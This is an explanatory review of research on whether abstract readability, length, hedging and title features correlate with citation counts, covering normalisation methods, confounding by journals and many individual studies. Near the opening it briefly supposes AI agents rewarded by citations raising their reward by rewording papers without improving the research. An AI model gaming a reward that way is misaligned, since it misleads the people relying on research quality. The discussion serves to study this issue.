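# Do writing style, readability and titles change how often a research paper is cited?

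## How presentation could affect citations, and how the effect is measured

A citation is a reference in one scholarly work to another. Universities and funders count citations as a rough measure of a paper's influence, and researchers in scientometrics, the quantitative study of science, have spent decades looking for properties of papers that are associated with high counts. These include properties of the research, such as its topic or the importance of its result, and properties of the writing, such as how long the title is, how dense the abstract (the summary at the head of the paper) is, and how modest or boastful the claims are.

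It is hard to tell whether the writing itself affects citations, because highly cited papers differ from rarely cited ones in many ways at once. The answer matters to authors and editors. It also matters for AI agents that write papers and receive a reward (the number that their training increases) based on citations. If wording itself increases citations, such an agent could raise its reward by changing its wording instead of improving its research.

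### Presentation and substance

Presentation is the title, wording, structure and framing of a paper, which an author can change while the methods, data and results stay the same. Substance is the question, methods, data, results and arguments. The line between them is clear in most cases and blurred in some important ones, as an invented abstract shows:

> We gave 120 adults with insomnia either a ten-minute breathing exercise or a leaflet about sleep. After six weeks the exercise group fell asleep 9 minutes sooner than the leaflet group (95% confidence interval 1 to 17 minutes). The exercise may help some people with insomnia fall asleep.

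An author who moves the result to the first sentence, or replaces "fall asleep" with "initiate sleep", changes only the presentation. Changing the last sentence to "The exercise shortens the time that people with insomnia take to fall asleep" also changes the substance, because removing "may" and "some" makes the conclusion stronger while the data stay the same. The interval reaches down to one minute, so a careful reader could accept the original sentence and reject the new one. If the bolder version collects more citations, some of them may come from people who wanted a source for the stronger claim. Calling the work "novel" also affects the substance, since that is a claim about earlier research that is either true or false.

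A paper's tone can also reflect how sound its research is. *The Language of Non Replicable Research* compares replicable and nonreplicable studies. It describes the language of the replicable studies as confident, detailed and complex, and that of the others as vaguer, with more markers of persuasion. A count of confident phrases in published papers therefore partly measures how sound the results are. Controlled rewriting avoids this problem. A researcher changes a paper's wording, keeps its substance and the strength of its claims the same, and compares how people judge the versions.

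### Citation counts as data

A few papers receive a large share of citations. Traag (2022), in *Citation models and research evaluation*, reviews attempts to describe this pattern and concludes that citation counts roughly follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. In a 2008 study covered by the review, Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year and found a lognormal distribution with a variance parameter of about 1.3. In that distribution, the median paper gets 52 percent of the average, and about 28 percent of papers get more than the average. Later work found that the fit is imperfect in some fields and that uncited papers need separate treatment.

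Citations also accumulate slowly. One study in the same review found that the distribution of citations to a journal's papers takes about ten years to settle. Luck plays a part too, and Traag points out that the same paper could have received a different number of citations. Because of this chance variation, a small effect of wording will not be detectable in a small sample.

Raw citation counts from different fields or years are not comparable, because fields differ in how much they cite and older papers have had longer to collect citations. Researchers usually correct for this with a field-normalised citation rate, which Lu, Bu and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Linguistic Complexity and Scientific Impact*, calculate by dividing a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same domain and year. A value of 1 is average. However, one very highly cited paper can raise the average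 far above what most papers achieve. To reduce this effect, Mike Thelwall's alternative, in *Three practical field normalised alternative indicator formulae for research evaluation* (2016), takes logarithms first. *Female citation impact superiority 1996-2018 in six out of seven English-speaking nations* (2019) applies this method by replacing each count c with ln(1 + c), averaging these values for each field and year, and dividing each paper's value by that average. Adding 1 is necessary because zero has no logarithm.

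Two invented fields with five papers each, all from the same year, show the difference.

| | Cell biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of the five papers | 0, 3, 5, 12, 180 | 0, 1, 2, 5, 12 |
| Average citations | 40 | 4 |
| Ordinary score of the paper with 12 | 12 ÷ 40 = 0.30 | 12 ÷ 4 = 3.00 |
| Average of ln(1 + c) | 2.19 | 1.23 |
| Log score of the paper with 12 | 2.56 ÷ 2.19 = 1.17 | 2.56 ÷ 1.23 = 2.09 |

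Twelve citations is an excellent result in the mathematics example and a respectable one in the cell biology example, where the paper with 12 ranks second of five. But the ordinary score puts that biology paper far below average. If the top biology paper had received 80 citations instead of 180, the ordinary score of the paper with 12 would have doubled from 0.30 to 0.60, while its log score would have risen only from 1.17 to 1.27.

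A regression can use ln(1 + c) as its outcome, with field and year as controls. A coefficient of 0.05 then means roughly 5 percent more citations (strictly, a 5 percent increase in 1 + c). Other researchers use models built for counts. Didegah and Thelwall, in *Which Factors Help Authors Produce the Highest Impact Research?*, fitted a "hurdle" model, which estimates separately whether a paper is cited at all and, if so, how many times.

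*The misuse of the nonlinear field normalization method* (2023) argues that nobody should add or average log-based citation scores, because the transformation does not preserve the distances between citation counts. The step from 0 to 1 citation counts as much as the step from 99 to 199. This is a serious problem when adding up scores to rank universities, but less serious when estimating the percentage gain from better wording. Even then, a gain on the log scale is a poor guide to total citations, which depend heavily on a few highly cited papers.

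### What readability scores measure

The writing needs a number too, and the commonest is a readability score, which estimates from the lengths of sentences and words how easy a text is to read. Three formulas recur in studies of research papers:

- Flesch Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)
- Flesch–Kincaid Grade Level = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59
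- Gunning Fog Index = 0.4 × (words ÷ sentences + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

A higher Flesch score means an easier text, whereas the other two measures give a US school grade, so a higher number means a harder text. Rudolf Flesch, who published his formula in 1948, gave example scores in *How to Write Plain English*: 92 for comics, 52 for *Time* and 43 for the *Wall Street Journal*, with 60 as the minimum for plain English. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975) produced the grade-level version in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas for Navy Enlisted Personnel*, for readers very different from journal referees. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) still uses the two Flesch measures because they are widely used in scientometrics.

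A hypothetical abstract has 200 words, 8 sentences and 380 syllables. It averages 25 words per sentence and 1.9 syllables per word, so its Flesch score is 206.835 − 25.375 − 160.74, or about 20.7, which is very difficult prose by Flesch's landmarks. Splitting two long sentences so that the same words make 10 sentences cuts the average to 20 words and raises the score to about 25.8. The grade level drops from 16.6 to 14.6, or two years of schooling, though the content has not changed. Replacing "utilization" with "use" three times in the original abstract would remove 12 syllables and also raise the Flesch score by about five points.

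Shuffling the words within every sentence would not change any of the three scores, because the formulas don't account for grammar, logical order, the definition of terms or what a reader already knows. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) also reports the criticism that long words and sentences may be appropriate in scientific text.

Readability formulas agreed only weakly with readers' ratings in a study by Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), *Evaluating the Evaluators*, which used 60 summaries of scientific papers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the correlation was 0.29 for Flesch Reading Ease, 0.21 for Gunning Fog and 0.16 for Flesch–Kincaid. Readers rated one summary, about acute respiratory distress syndrome, 4.05 out of 5, yet most formulas put it at college level or above. It contained long technical terms but explained the syndrome as "a very serious lung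 disease". Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025), in *Readability Reconsidered*, classified the reasons behind 90 readability judgements. Vocabulary came up most, but people also mentioned examples, the amount of detail and whether the topic belonged to school or university.

In *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) used the eye movements of 638 adults, rather than ratings, to measure how easily they read. The adults read paragraphs from news articles, some in the original and some simplified by language teachers. The change in a paragraph's readability score poorly predicted the change in how easily people read it. Most of the traditional formulas predicted reading ease better when the researchers compared texts with different content, which suggests that the scores partly reflect topic.

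A noisy measure tends to hide a real effect, so a zero correlation between Flesch scores and citations would not prove that clarity is irrelevant. A measure that partly tracks topic can also produce a correlation where wording has no effect, because some topics attract more citations than others. Using several formulas helps little because their inputs are so similar. Didegah and Thelwall computed seven and found that the Flesch score correlated at around 0.8 with the other six. Lu and colleagues used a wider range of measures, such as clauses per sentence and the ratio of different words to total words, but these are also counts of surface features.

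### Two routes from wording to citations

Presentation could affect citations directly by influencing the people who might cite a paper. They have to find the paper, decide from its title and abstract to open it, understand it, and remember it when they write. Kousha and Thelwall (2022) suggest in *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* that an interesting or informative title may attract readers, some of whom later cite the paper. Small advantages could compound. If better wording raised the chances of opening, understanding and remembering a paper by 10 percent each, citations would rise by 33 percent.

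Presentation could affect citations indirectly, through editors and referees. If they favour the better presented of two equally good manuscripts, that manuscript ends up in a more visible journal, which could bring it many more citations. *Inferring the causal effect of journals on citations* (Traag, 2019) started from 1.34 million preprints, which are papers posted online before journal publication, and found the published versions of 727,186 of them. A journal cannot affect the citations a preprint receives before publication, so those citations indicate how citable the paper is regardless of the journal. Traag's model gives each paper a latent citation rate and each journal a multiplier that applies to this rate after publication.

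High-impact journals both selected papers with higher latent citation rates and raised the citations of what they published. For condensed-matter physics papers from 2016, publication in *Nature* multiplied the citation rate by 6.0 to 9.9. By the model's rough estimate, a paper with 200 citations in *Nature* would have had fewer than 10 as a preprint alone. The estimates come mostly from physics and mathematics, and they leave out citations from other preprints, which may inflate the journal's share. Still, if the true multiplier is near this size, a slight editorial preference for good presentation could produce a noticeable gap in citations.

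This makes it hard for anyone analysing published papers to decide whether to compare only papers from the same journal. A good reason to do so is that the journal is a confounder, meaning it affects both the writing and the citations. Journals impose length limits and house styles, and they serve different audiences. If a famous journal requires short titles, short titles will be associated with high citation counts even if shortening a title does nothing. The differences between journals are large enough to obscure most effects of style. In Didegah and Thelwall's data, a one-point rise in the journal's impact factor (roughly, the average citations of its recent papers) was associated with 31.9 percent more citations in chemistry, 27.8 percent in the social sciences and 15.6 percent in biology and biochemistry.

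But controlling for the journal also hides any effect that clear writing has by helping a paper get into a more cited journal. Imagine 200 manuscripts of equal substance, half of them clear and half muddled. Papers in journal A average 20 citations and papers in journal B average 5, however clear the writing. Journal A takes 60 of the clear manuscripts and 40 of the muddled ones, and B takes the rest. The clear papers then average 14 citations and the muddled ones 11, so clarity adds 3 citations, or 27 percent. A researcher who controls for the journal finds no difference within either journal and reports that clarity has no effect. The journal here is a mediator, a step through which the cause acts, and Rohrer (2018), in *Thinking clearly about correlations and causation*, lists statistical control for mediators among the ways of harming a causal analysis. Traag makes a similar point about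 research evaluation, that correcting citations for the journal blocks the causal pathways that run through it.

Controlling for the journal can even reverse the sign of the estimated effect. If editors accept papers whose combined importance and clarity pass some bar, the unclear papers they accept must, on average, be more important than the clear ones. Since more important papers tend to be cited more, comparing papers within the journal will understate the benefit of clear writing and may make it appear harmful.

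An estimate that doesn't control for the journal includes both routes and the confounding, while one that does covers at best the direct route, so it makes sense to report both estimates and compare them. There are also confounders besides the journal. Famous authors may write differently and be cited however they write, and Didegah and Thelwall suggest that hard-to-read abstracts may be more common in highly cited specialities, such as the more quantitative ones. Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2022), in *Twin Papers*, note that most studies of what drives citations are observational and investigate only correlations. Klebel and Traag, in *Introduction to causality in science studies*, criticise many publications in the area for making causal claims that their methods can't support.

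### Easy prose or difficult prose

If presentation affects citations, it could favor either easy or difficult writing. The ease hypothesis is that people trust, like and remember what they can read without effort. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency. The prestige hypothesis is that difficult prose signals expertise, because readers who cannot follow a paper conclude that it must be advanced.

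*Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* (Armstrong, 1980) is the best-known statement of the prestige view. Armstrong named it the Dr. Fox hypothesis after an actor in an earlier experiment. The actor gave a deliberately nonsensical lecture, on a subject he knew nothing about, to 55 social workers, psychologists, educators and other professionals, who found it clear and stimulating.

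Armstrong first compared ten management journals and found that the harder a journal was to read, the more prestigious 20 academics considered it (a correlation of 0.67). This is weak evidence because the list ran from *Administrative Science Quarterly* (Flesch score 20.2) to *Supervisory Management* (54.3), and research journals presumably cover harder subjects than magazines for supervisors. To address this objection, Armstrong ran a second test, an early case of controlled rewriting, using the concluding sections of four published papers. Each section had an easier version, with shorter words and sentences, and two also had a harder version. Thirty-two management academics rated the competence of the research from 1 to 7 without knowing the author or the journal.

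The easy versions were rated lowest. For the two passages that existed in all three forms, the average rating was about 3.5 for the easy version, 4.1 for the original and 3.9 for the difficult one. Simplifying the text lowered its rating, but making it harder than the original did not raise it. In a later reply to critics, *Readability and Prestige in Scientific Journals*, Armstrong (1989) proposed that difficulty adds prestige only up to the point where a text looks like science. Armstrong saw no apparent change in content after the rewriting, but the simplification cut mainly adverbs and adjectives, and some of those may have been the qualifications that make a conclusion look careful.

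Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, found the opposite. In one experiment, 71 Stanford undergraduates judged excerpts from applications to graduate school on a scale from −7 (confident rejection) to 7 (confident acceptance). The originals averaged 0.67, and versions with the longest available synonym for every noun, verb and adjective averaged −2.1. Clumsy synonyms could explain the lower ratings, so another experiment replaced the long words in an especially wordy sociology dissertation abstract with shorter ones. Students who read the simplified version rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7, compared with 4.26 for the original.

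The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look. Armstrong's easy passages were far simpler than anything in the easiest journals, whereas students still found Oppenheimer's simplified abstract fairly difficult (4.9 on a 7-point scale). Readers may favour simpler text until it stops sounding like research. Armstrong's judges were also academics with refereeing experience, while Oppenheimer's were undergraduates, and neither group had to decide whether to cite anything. It is quite possible that difficult prose impresses referees while easy prose helps later readers. These effects would then offset each other, and published papers could show almost no overall correlation between readability and citations even though presentation mattered at both stages.

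## Correlations between abstract readability and citations

Most of the large studies found that papers with harder-to-read abstracts had slightly more citations, a few found that papers with easier ones had more, and several found no relation large enough to act on. In studies that compared individual papers, the correlation between readability scores and citations was almost always weak, at 0.1 or less in either direction.

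A correlation of that size isn't always negligible, because luck and substance account for so much of the variation in citations. If citations follow the lognormal distribution described above, with a variance parameter of 1.3, a correlation of 0.05 means about 6 percent more citations for each standard deviation of readability (a measure of spread around the average, about 12 points for the Flesch scores of abstracts). A correlation of 0.1 means about 12 percent more. These percentages describe differences between papers, and would equal the gain from rewriting an abstract only if there were no confounders.

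### Harder abstracts with more citations

The largest correlations come from *Are the abstracts of high impact articles more readable?* (Gazni, 2011), which covered 264,156 articles from five leading American universities. According to Kousha and Thelwall, its correlations between Flesch scores and citations ranged from −0.469 to −0.821, so abstracts that were harder to read tended to have more citations.

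These figures differ greatly from the rest of the literature, probably because they describe groups of papers. Kousha and Thelwall give the citation measure as "citation per paper", which suggests that Gazni correlated averages. Averaging inflates a correlation because it cancels out most of the luck in individual citation counts. Suppose the correlation between Flesch score and citations is 0.1 across individual papers. Sorting the papers by Flesch score, dividing them into groups of 100 and correlating the group averages will give about 0.7. That figure is correct for the groups but is little help in predicting how often any one paper will be cited.

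Didegah and Thelwall suggest that the choice of universities may also have mattered. Readers might be impressed by a difficult abstract from a famous institution but see an equally difficult one from a less famous institution as a sign of incompetence.

*Impact of lexical and sentiment factors on the popularity of scientific papers* (Sienkiewicz and Altmann, 2016) has the largest sample, with 4.3 million articles published from 1995 to 2004 in more than 1,500 journals. Sienkiewicz and Altmann counted citations up to the end of 2014 and analysed each journal separately, so differences between journals cannot explain their results. They used quantile regression, which estimates how a chosen point in the range of citations, such as the median, changes as abstracts get harder to read. Harder abstracts, as measured by the Gunning Fog Index, were associated with a higher median in 68 percent of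 journals and a higher 98th percentile, which represents the most cited papers, in 73 percent.

If difficulty and citations were unrelated, about half the journals would show a positive slope by chance, so the tendency is real. But in nearly a third of journals the slope for the median was negative. The size of the effect is less clear than its direction. Sienkiewicz and Altmann call the influence of their textual measures weak because in most journals one standard deviation changed the logarithm of citations by less than 0.5. That bound is loose, since an increase of 0.5 would mean 65 percent more citations. They also tested each measure separately, so a journal's harder abstracts may have come from its more cited specialities or its larger teams.

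Ante (2022), in *The relationship between readability and scientific impact*, examined 135,502 abstracts on 12 emerging technologies, including artificial intelligence, big data and virtual reality. According to Kousha and Thelwall, the top 10 percent and top 1 percent of papers by citations had abstracts that were significantly harder to read, and uncited papers almost always had easier ones. Times Higher Education's *Need a citation?* (2022) covered the study with the advice "make your paper harder to read". De Winter (2024), in *Can ChatGPT be used to predict citation counts, readership, and social media*, points out that Ante's correlations did not exceed 0.1. Wang, Liu and Zhou (2022) found a similarly weak relation in the same direction among 71,628 abstracts from language and linguistics journals.

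Hu, Wang and Deng (2021), in *Analysis of the scientific literature's abstract writing style and citations*, also found that highly cited papers had less readable abstracts. They compared the abstracts of 10,000 highly cited papers with those of 10,000 uncited papers. The highly cited papers' abstracts had longer sentences, more complex syntax and more specialised words. Comparing extremes makes a difference easier to detect but tends to exaggerate it, because most papers fall between the two groups. Uncited papers are also likely to differ from highly cited ones in topic, audience and journal.

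### Easier abstracts with more citations

The best-known result on the other side comes from Letchford, Preis and Moat's *The advantage of simple paper abstracts* (2015). They downloaded the 30,000 most cited papers of each year from 1999 to 2008, roughly the top 1 percent, and kept 216,280 after cleaning the data. They measured simplicity by how often an abstract's words appear in English books indexed by Google, because people in psychology experiments recognise common words faster than rare ones.

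Their model controlled for the journal, the year and the number of authors. Doubling the typical word frequency of an abstract was associated with 0.70 percent more citations, and each additional five-letter word with 0.02 percent fewer. For a paper with 200 citations, that is one or two more citations for an abstract with much more common words, and about two more for an abstract 50 words shorter.

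Bastian (2016), in *How to spot research spin*, objected that this study's abstract reported only the analyses that supported its hypothesis. For instance, it left out that, within the same journal, papers with longer abstracts had slightly more citations. Bastian also doubted that common words are simple, since "linear" and "genetic" appear in Google's books more often than "apple".

Letchford told Retraction Watch, in *Papers with simpler abstracts are cited more, study suggests*, that the correlation does not necessarily imply causation. The study gives three possible explanations: easy abstracts may attract readers, high-impact journals may demand short abstracts written for a wide audience, or authors may describe larger advances in fewer and less technical words. In the third case, the importance of the result would affect both the wording and the citations.

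In economics, clearer writing may go with more citations. Dowling, Hammami and Zreik (2018) studied 3,229 articles from *Economics Letters* from 2003 to 2012 and found that those with higher Flesch scores had more citations. De Winter notes that the relation was clearest for papers on methods and macroeconomics. Because all the articles came from one journal, differences between journals can't explain the result, but it may not hold for economics as a whole.

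In *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) ranked papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, by citations within each year from 1987 to 2024. The abstracts of the most cited tenth had an average Flesch score of 20.76, compared with 18.66 for the least cited tenth. They conclude that readable NeurIPS papers tend to receive more citations and that less readable ones risk reaching a smaller audience.

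The gap is statistically significant, with about 2,450 papers in each group, but very small. The published margins of error imply a standard deviation of about 12 points, so the groups differ by about 0.17 standard deviations. In a random pair with one paper from each group, the highly cited paper would have the easier abstract about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The two groups also come from opposite ends of the citation ranking. Assuming a steady relation across all papers, the gap corresponds to an overall correlation of only about 0.05.

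Cutting five syllables from a 200-word abstract, or two words from its average sentence, would change its readability score by as much as the gap between the most and least cited papers. Few readers would notice either change. The average NeurIPS abstract became about 11 points harder to read between 1987 and 2024, which is five times that gap.

On 12 of the 15 measures that Rangarajan and Krishnan report, the abstracts of highly cited papers were more readable. This agreement adds little support, because the measures share most of their inputs. The three that gave the opposite result (Dale–Chall, Coleman–Liau and FORCAST) depend largely on vocabulary. The highly cited papers' abstracts had sentences that were 1.24 words shorter on average, but their words were not clearly easier.

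### Little or no relation

Didegah and Thelwall controlled for more variables than most studies, including the journal's impact factor, the number and impact of the references, the numbers of authors, institutions and countries, and the lengths of the paper, title and abstract. In biology and biochemistry, abstracts that scored 20 points easier on the Flesch scale were associated with 6.1 percent fewer citations. Twenty points covers about the whole normal range, and they judged the difference too small for authors to worry about. They found no significant relation in chemistry or the social sciences, and readability did not predict whether a paper went uncited in any of the three fields. Because the model held the journal's impact factor constant, it can at best measure the direct effect of wording on citations, not any effect through the journal that publishes the paper.

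Lei and Yan (2016) also found little or no relation between readability and citations in the abstracts and full articles of four information science journals. Stremersch, Verniers and Verhoef (2007), as cited by Kousha and Thelwall, found a correlation of −0.02 between Flesch scores and citations for the full text of 1,825 marketing articles. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* reports that citations were weakly, and usually negatively, related to abstract complexity among articles that UK universities submitted for national assessment.

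These results may be weak partly because reading and citing are different activities. *Do Linguistic Style and Readability of Scientific Abstracts affect their Virality?* (2012) compared the most cited, most downloaded and most bookmarked papers with a baseline group. The most downloaded papers had easier abstracts than the baseline and the most bookmarked had harder ones, while the most cited did not differ significantly. So easy abstracts may attract readers who never write a paper on the subject.

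### Length, headings and specialised terms

Abstract length is more consistently associated with citations than readability is. Sienkiewicz and Altmann found that longer abstracts went with a higher median number of citations in 97 percent of journals. In *Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science*, Weinberger, Evans and Allesina (2015) tested common writing advice on one million abstracts from eight fields. Papers with longer abstracts had more citations in every field, contrary to the advice to keep abstracts short, although shorter sentences went with more citations in mathematics and physics. Didegah and Thelwall estimated 0.2 percent more citations per extra word in biology and the social sciences and 0.1 percent in chemistry. They call the association minor, but 50 extra words would go with about 10 percent more citations in biology and the social sciences, which is more than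 they found for the whole normal range of readability.

A longer abstract could help a paper get cited in two ways. It gives readers more information to judge whether the paper is useful to them, and it contains more of the words that people type into a search engine. Weinberger and colleagues favour the second explanation. In a passage that Bastian quotes, they suggest that scientists may prefer to read short, simple prose, but that when scientists write a paper, "the limiting step is the ability to find the right article". On this view, an abstract's readability matters less than the search terms it includes.

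But the correlation may also come from a minority of very short abstracts. Kousha and Thelwall point out that some items in citation databases are corrections or brief comments with only a sentence or two of summary, and few people cite these. An early study of *The Lancet* fits this explanation. Kostoff (2007) found that the most cited articles had abstracts with 2.5 to 7 times as many words as the least cited, a difference too large to come from some authors being wordier than others. Letchford and colleagues studied only highly cited papers, which would exclude nearly all such minor items, and found that the relation between length and citations almost disappeared within journals. This also fits the explanation but isn't conclusive, because restricting a sample to the top 1 percent weakens most correlations.

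Headings such as "Methods" and "Results" make an abstract easier to read without changing the length of its words or sentences. The evidence linking these structured abstracts to citations is thin and mixed. Kousha and Thelwall cite a study of 545 psychiatry articles that found a correlation of 0.03 between structured abstracts and citations, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. They also cite a study of 757 clinical articles in which those with structured abstracts had fewer citations.

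Specialised terms should increase citations if the main obstacle to being cited is that researchers can't find the paper. Bastian reports that in Weinberger and colleagues' data, abstracts with simpler and more common words had fewer citations. Martínez and Mammola (2021) found the opposite in cave science, where papers with more specialised terms had fewer citations. Their title, *Specialized terminology reduces the number of citations of scientific papers*, describes this correlation as causal.

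The two findings are compatible if the benefit of a term depends on how many people know it. A standard term helps specialists find a paper, but a term that only a small group uses brings in few searchers and may put off everyone else. This would matter more in a subject like cave science, which draws on biology, geology and other disciplines. Such obscure terms can be common. Rangarajan and Krishnan found that 89 percent of the different acronyms in NeurIPS abstracts appeared fewer than ten times in the whole collection, so hardly anyone would have searched for them. Rangarajan and Krishnan did not test whether papers with more of these acronyms had fewer citations.

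### Full texts and ratings by a language model

Readability formulas are crude and abstracts are short, so some researchers have tried to use better measures and longer texts. Lu and colleagues computed 12 measures of complexity for the full text of 36,400 biology and 1,797 psychology articles from the publisher PLOS. They compared the most cited 1 percent of articles, the next 9 percent and the rest.

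In biology, most of the measures differed significantly between the groups. The most cited articles had slightly longer sentences, more clauses, and more adjectives and adverbs. But the average number of clauses per sentence differed by no more than 0.05, or one extra clause in 20 sentences. In psychology nothing differed significantly, though the most cited group had only 17 articles. Lu and colleagues conclude that complexity has no practically significant relation to citations. About 90 percent of the biology articles came from a single journal, *PLOS ONE*, so the study could not detect an effect that works through acceptance by more prestigious journals.

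De Winter replaced the formulas with judgements by GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. In April 2023 the model rated 2,222 abstracts from *PLOS ONE* from 0 to 100 on each of 60 descriptions, such as "rigorous", "exciting" and "easy to understand". The individual ratings were unreliable, because when GPT-4 rated the same abstracts again on the same description, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.27 on average. De Winter therefore averaged four runs, combined the descriptions into scores for quality, accessibility and novelty, and compared these with the citations the papers had received about two years after publication.

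The model's rating of accessibility correlated with citations at 0.08 to 0.17, depending on the citation database. Novelty correlated at 0.18 and quality at 0.05 to 0.10. The Flesch score correlated at about −0.05, so abstracts that were harder to read by that formula were cited slightly more, whereas the stronger correlation with the model's rating ran towards easier abstracts. On the scale given earlier, a correlation of 0.17 would mean about 21 percent more citations per standard deviation.

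Not all of that can be credited to the writing, because the accessibility score included the description "nontechnical", and a nontechnical abstract often has a nontechnical subject, which more people can follow and use. Accessibility correlated much more strongly with the number of people who had saved the paper in the reference manager Mendeley (0.40) than with citations. De Winter also found cases where the topic or a stock phrase had affected the model's ratings. The model rated one abstract as controversial, presumably because the paper was about tax evasion, and another as original, seemingly because it contained the phrase "We present novel". The scores therefore reflect substance as well as presentation, and de Winter acknowledges that the abstract may only reflect the quality of the paper.

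### Why the studies disagree

The table puts the results for individual papers on one scale. A plus sign means that harder text went with more citations.

| Study | Papers | Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didegah and Thelwall, biology | 16,058 | Flesch score | +0.07 |
| Ante | 135,502 | Readability formulas | + (0.1 at most) |
| De Winter | 2,222 | Flesch score | +0.05 to +0.06 |
| Rangarajan and Krishnan | 4,929 | Flesch score | about −0.05 (estimated from the gap) |
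| Letchford and colleagues | 216,279 | Word frequency, within journal and year | −0.03 |
| De Winter | 2,222 | GPT-4's accessibility rating | −0.08 to −0.17 |

The correlations for readability formulas and word frequency are all close to zero. Large samples make the studies seem to disagree more than they do. With 216,279 papers, even a correlation of 0.004 is statistically significant, so a very large study will nearly always report a significant result in one direction or the other. Small studies can miss real correlations. A study of 196 medical articles, cited by Letchford and colleagues, found no relation between abstract length and citations. But a sample of that size would miss a correlation of 0.14, about what Didegah and Thelwall found for length, roughly half the time.

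When the true relation is this weak, a small bias, such as one from differences between journals, can change the sign of the measured correlation. Across the 955 journals in Letchford and colleagues' data, those with shorter abstracts had more citations per paper, with a correlation of −0.18. Within journals the correlation was +0.01, and even that disappeared when they analysed each year separately. Journals' limits on abstract length probably explain part of the gap. *Science*, for instance, limits abstracts to 125 words.

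Differences between fields have a similar effect when specialities with harder abstracts are also cited more. Didegah and Thelwall did not adjust citations for differences between specialities within their three fields, so this could explain their result for biology.

The period matters because both prose and citation counts change with time. The average Flesch score of NeurIPS abstracts fell from about 24 in 1987 to about 13 in 2024, so an abstract scoring 18 would have been harder to read than average in 1987 but easier than average in 2024. Pooling the raw citation counts from all years would show more citations for easier abstracts simply because they were older. Rangarajan and Krishnan avoided this by ranking papers within each year.

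Studies have also covered different parts of the citation range. Letchford and colleagues studied only the top 1 percent, which Thelwall called a major limitation when speaking to Retraction Watch, and Hu and colleagues included only highly cited and uncited papers. This choice can change the result. In about a third of the journals that Sienkiewicz and Altmann analysed, the slope for the Fog Index differed clearly between typical and top-cited papers, and in most of those journals it was more favourable to difficult abstracts among the top-cited papers.

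Testing many features at once produces some findings by chance. Hu and colleagues compared 108 language features, and at the usual 5 percent threshold about five would look significant even if the two groups wrote identically. With 20,000 papers, though, a gap of only 0.03 standard deviations is enough for significance, so trivial real differences are a greater concern than chance findings. Choosing which results to report adds to the problem. Bastian notes that Letchford and colleagues did not say how many of their analyses they had planned in advance.

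Different measures of the same property can give conflicting results. Sienkiewicz and Altmann measured the variety of an abstract's vocabulary in two ways. Herdan's C divides the logarithm of the number of different words by the logarithm of the total number of words. A z-index compares the number of different words with what is normal for an abstract of that length. More varied vocabulary went with a higher median number of citations in 28 percent of journals by Herdan's C and in 82 percent by the z-index. Herdan's C falls as a text gets longer, and longer abstracts have more citations, so its results largely reflected length.

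Readability formulas may reflect a similar mixture. In de Winter's data, abstracts with easier Flesch scores were rated higher on accessibility (a correlation of 0.13) but lower on novelty (−0.21), and higher ratings on either went with more citations. Together, these opposing tendencies would produce a correlation between Flesch scores and citations of about −0.02, which is close to zero and has the same sign as the −0.05 that de Winter observed. A formula can therefore show almost no relation to citations even when papers that seem easier to understand are cited more.

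## Correlations between titles and citations: length, form and humour

Most correlations between titles and citations are as weak as those for readability. Short titles correlate with more citations among the most cited papers, but among typical papers the correlation is close to zero and often reversed. Titles with colons correlate with more citations in several large samples, while titles that name species correlate with fewer. Papers with funny titles tend to be cited less than others or about as often, though the jokes themselves may attract readers, according to one study.

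### Short titles among the most cited papers

*The advantage of short paper titles* (Letchford, Moat and Preis, 2015), by the team behind the study of simple abstracts, has the best-known result. It compared citations with title length in characters for the 20,000 most cited papers of each year from 2007 to 2013, 140,000 in all, using Kendall's τ, a correlation based on comparing papers in pairs. For 2010, τ was −0.07, which means that in a random pair, ignoring ties, the paper with the shorter title had more citations about 53.5 percent of the time. Papers with shorter titles also tended to have more citations in each of the other years.

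Adjusting for the journal reduced the 2010 figure to −0.02, or 51 percent of pairs. The link remained significant for 2007 to 2010 and disappeared for 2011 to 2013. Papers from 2013 were less than two years old when the team collected the citation counts in late 2014. Chance has a larger effect on citation counts this early, so a link this weak would be hard to detect.

As with abstracts, the correlation was stronger across journals, at −0.19 in 2010 between a journal's median title length and its median citations. But this does not mean that shortening a title brings a paper more citations. *Title length* (Bramoullé and Ductor, 2018) found that economics titles average 61 characters in the five most prestigious journals and 81 in unranked ones. Cutting 20 characters from a title would not move the paper to a more prestigious journal, unless brevity also helps with acceptance. Letchford and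 colleagues offer much the same three explanations as in their study of abstracts, and only one, that short titles are easier to understand, would be an effect of wording on readers.

The sample is also a problem because it covers only the top 1.1 to 1.5 percent of papers. Sienkiewicz and Altmann used the full range of citations and found that the relation between title length and citations changes direction as citations increase. Among the least cited papers, longer titles went with more citations in 71 percent of journals. This share fell to 56 percent among typical papers and 28 percent among the most cited. They conclude that citations vary more among papers with short titles, which can be cited very often or very rarely.

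Looking only at the most cited papers can give a misleading picture of how title length relates to citations. Suppose a journal publishes 100 papers with short titles, of which 10 get 300 citations, 45 get 20 and 45 get 5. It also publishes 100 papers with long titles, of which 5 get 250 citations, 70 get 25 and 25 get 5. The median is higher for the long titles, at 25 citations against 20. But among the 15 most cited papers, ten have short titles and 300 citations each, while five have long titles and 250 each. Shorter titles would be good advice only for authors who knew in advance that their paper would be among the most cited.

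The same caution applies to Hudson's study of about 155,000 papers that UK universities submitted to the 2014 national research assessment. According to Times Higher Education's *Long research titles 'have lower impact'* (2016), papers with longer titles were cited less in 10 of the 11 subject groups. Universities choose which papers to submit, presumably their strongest.

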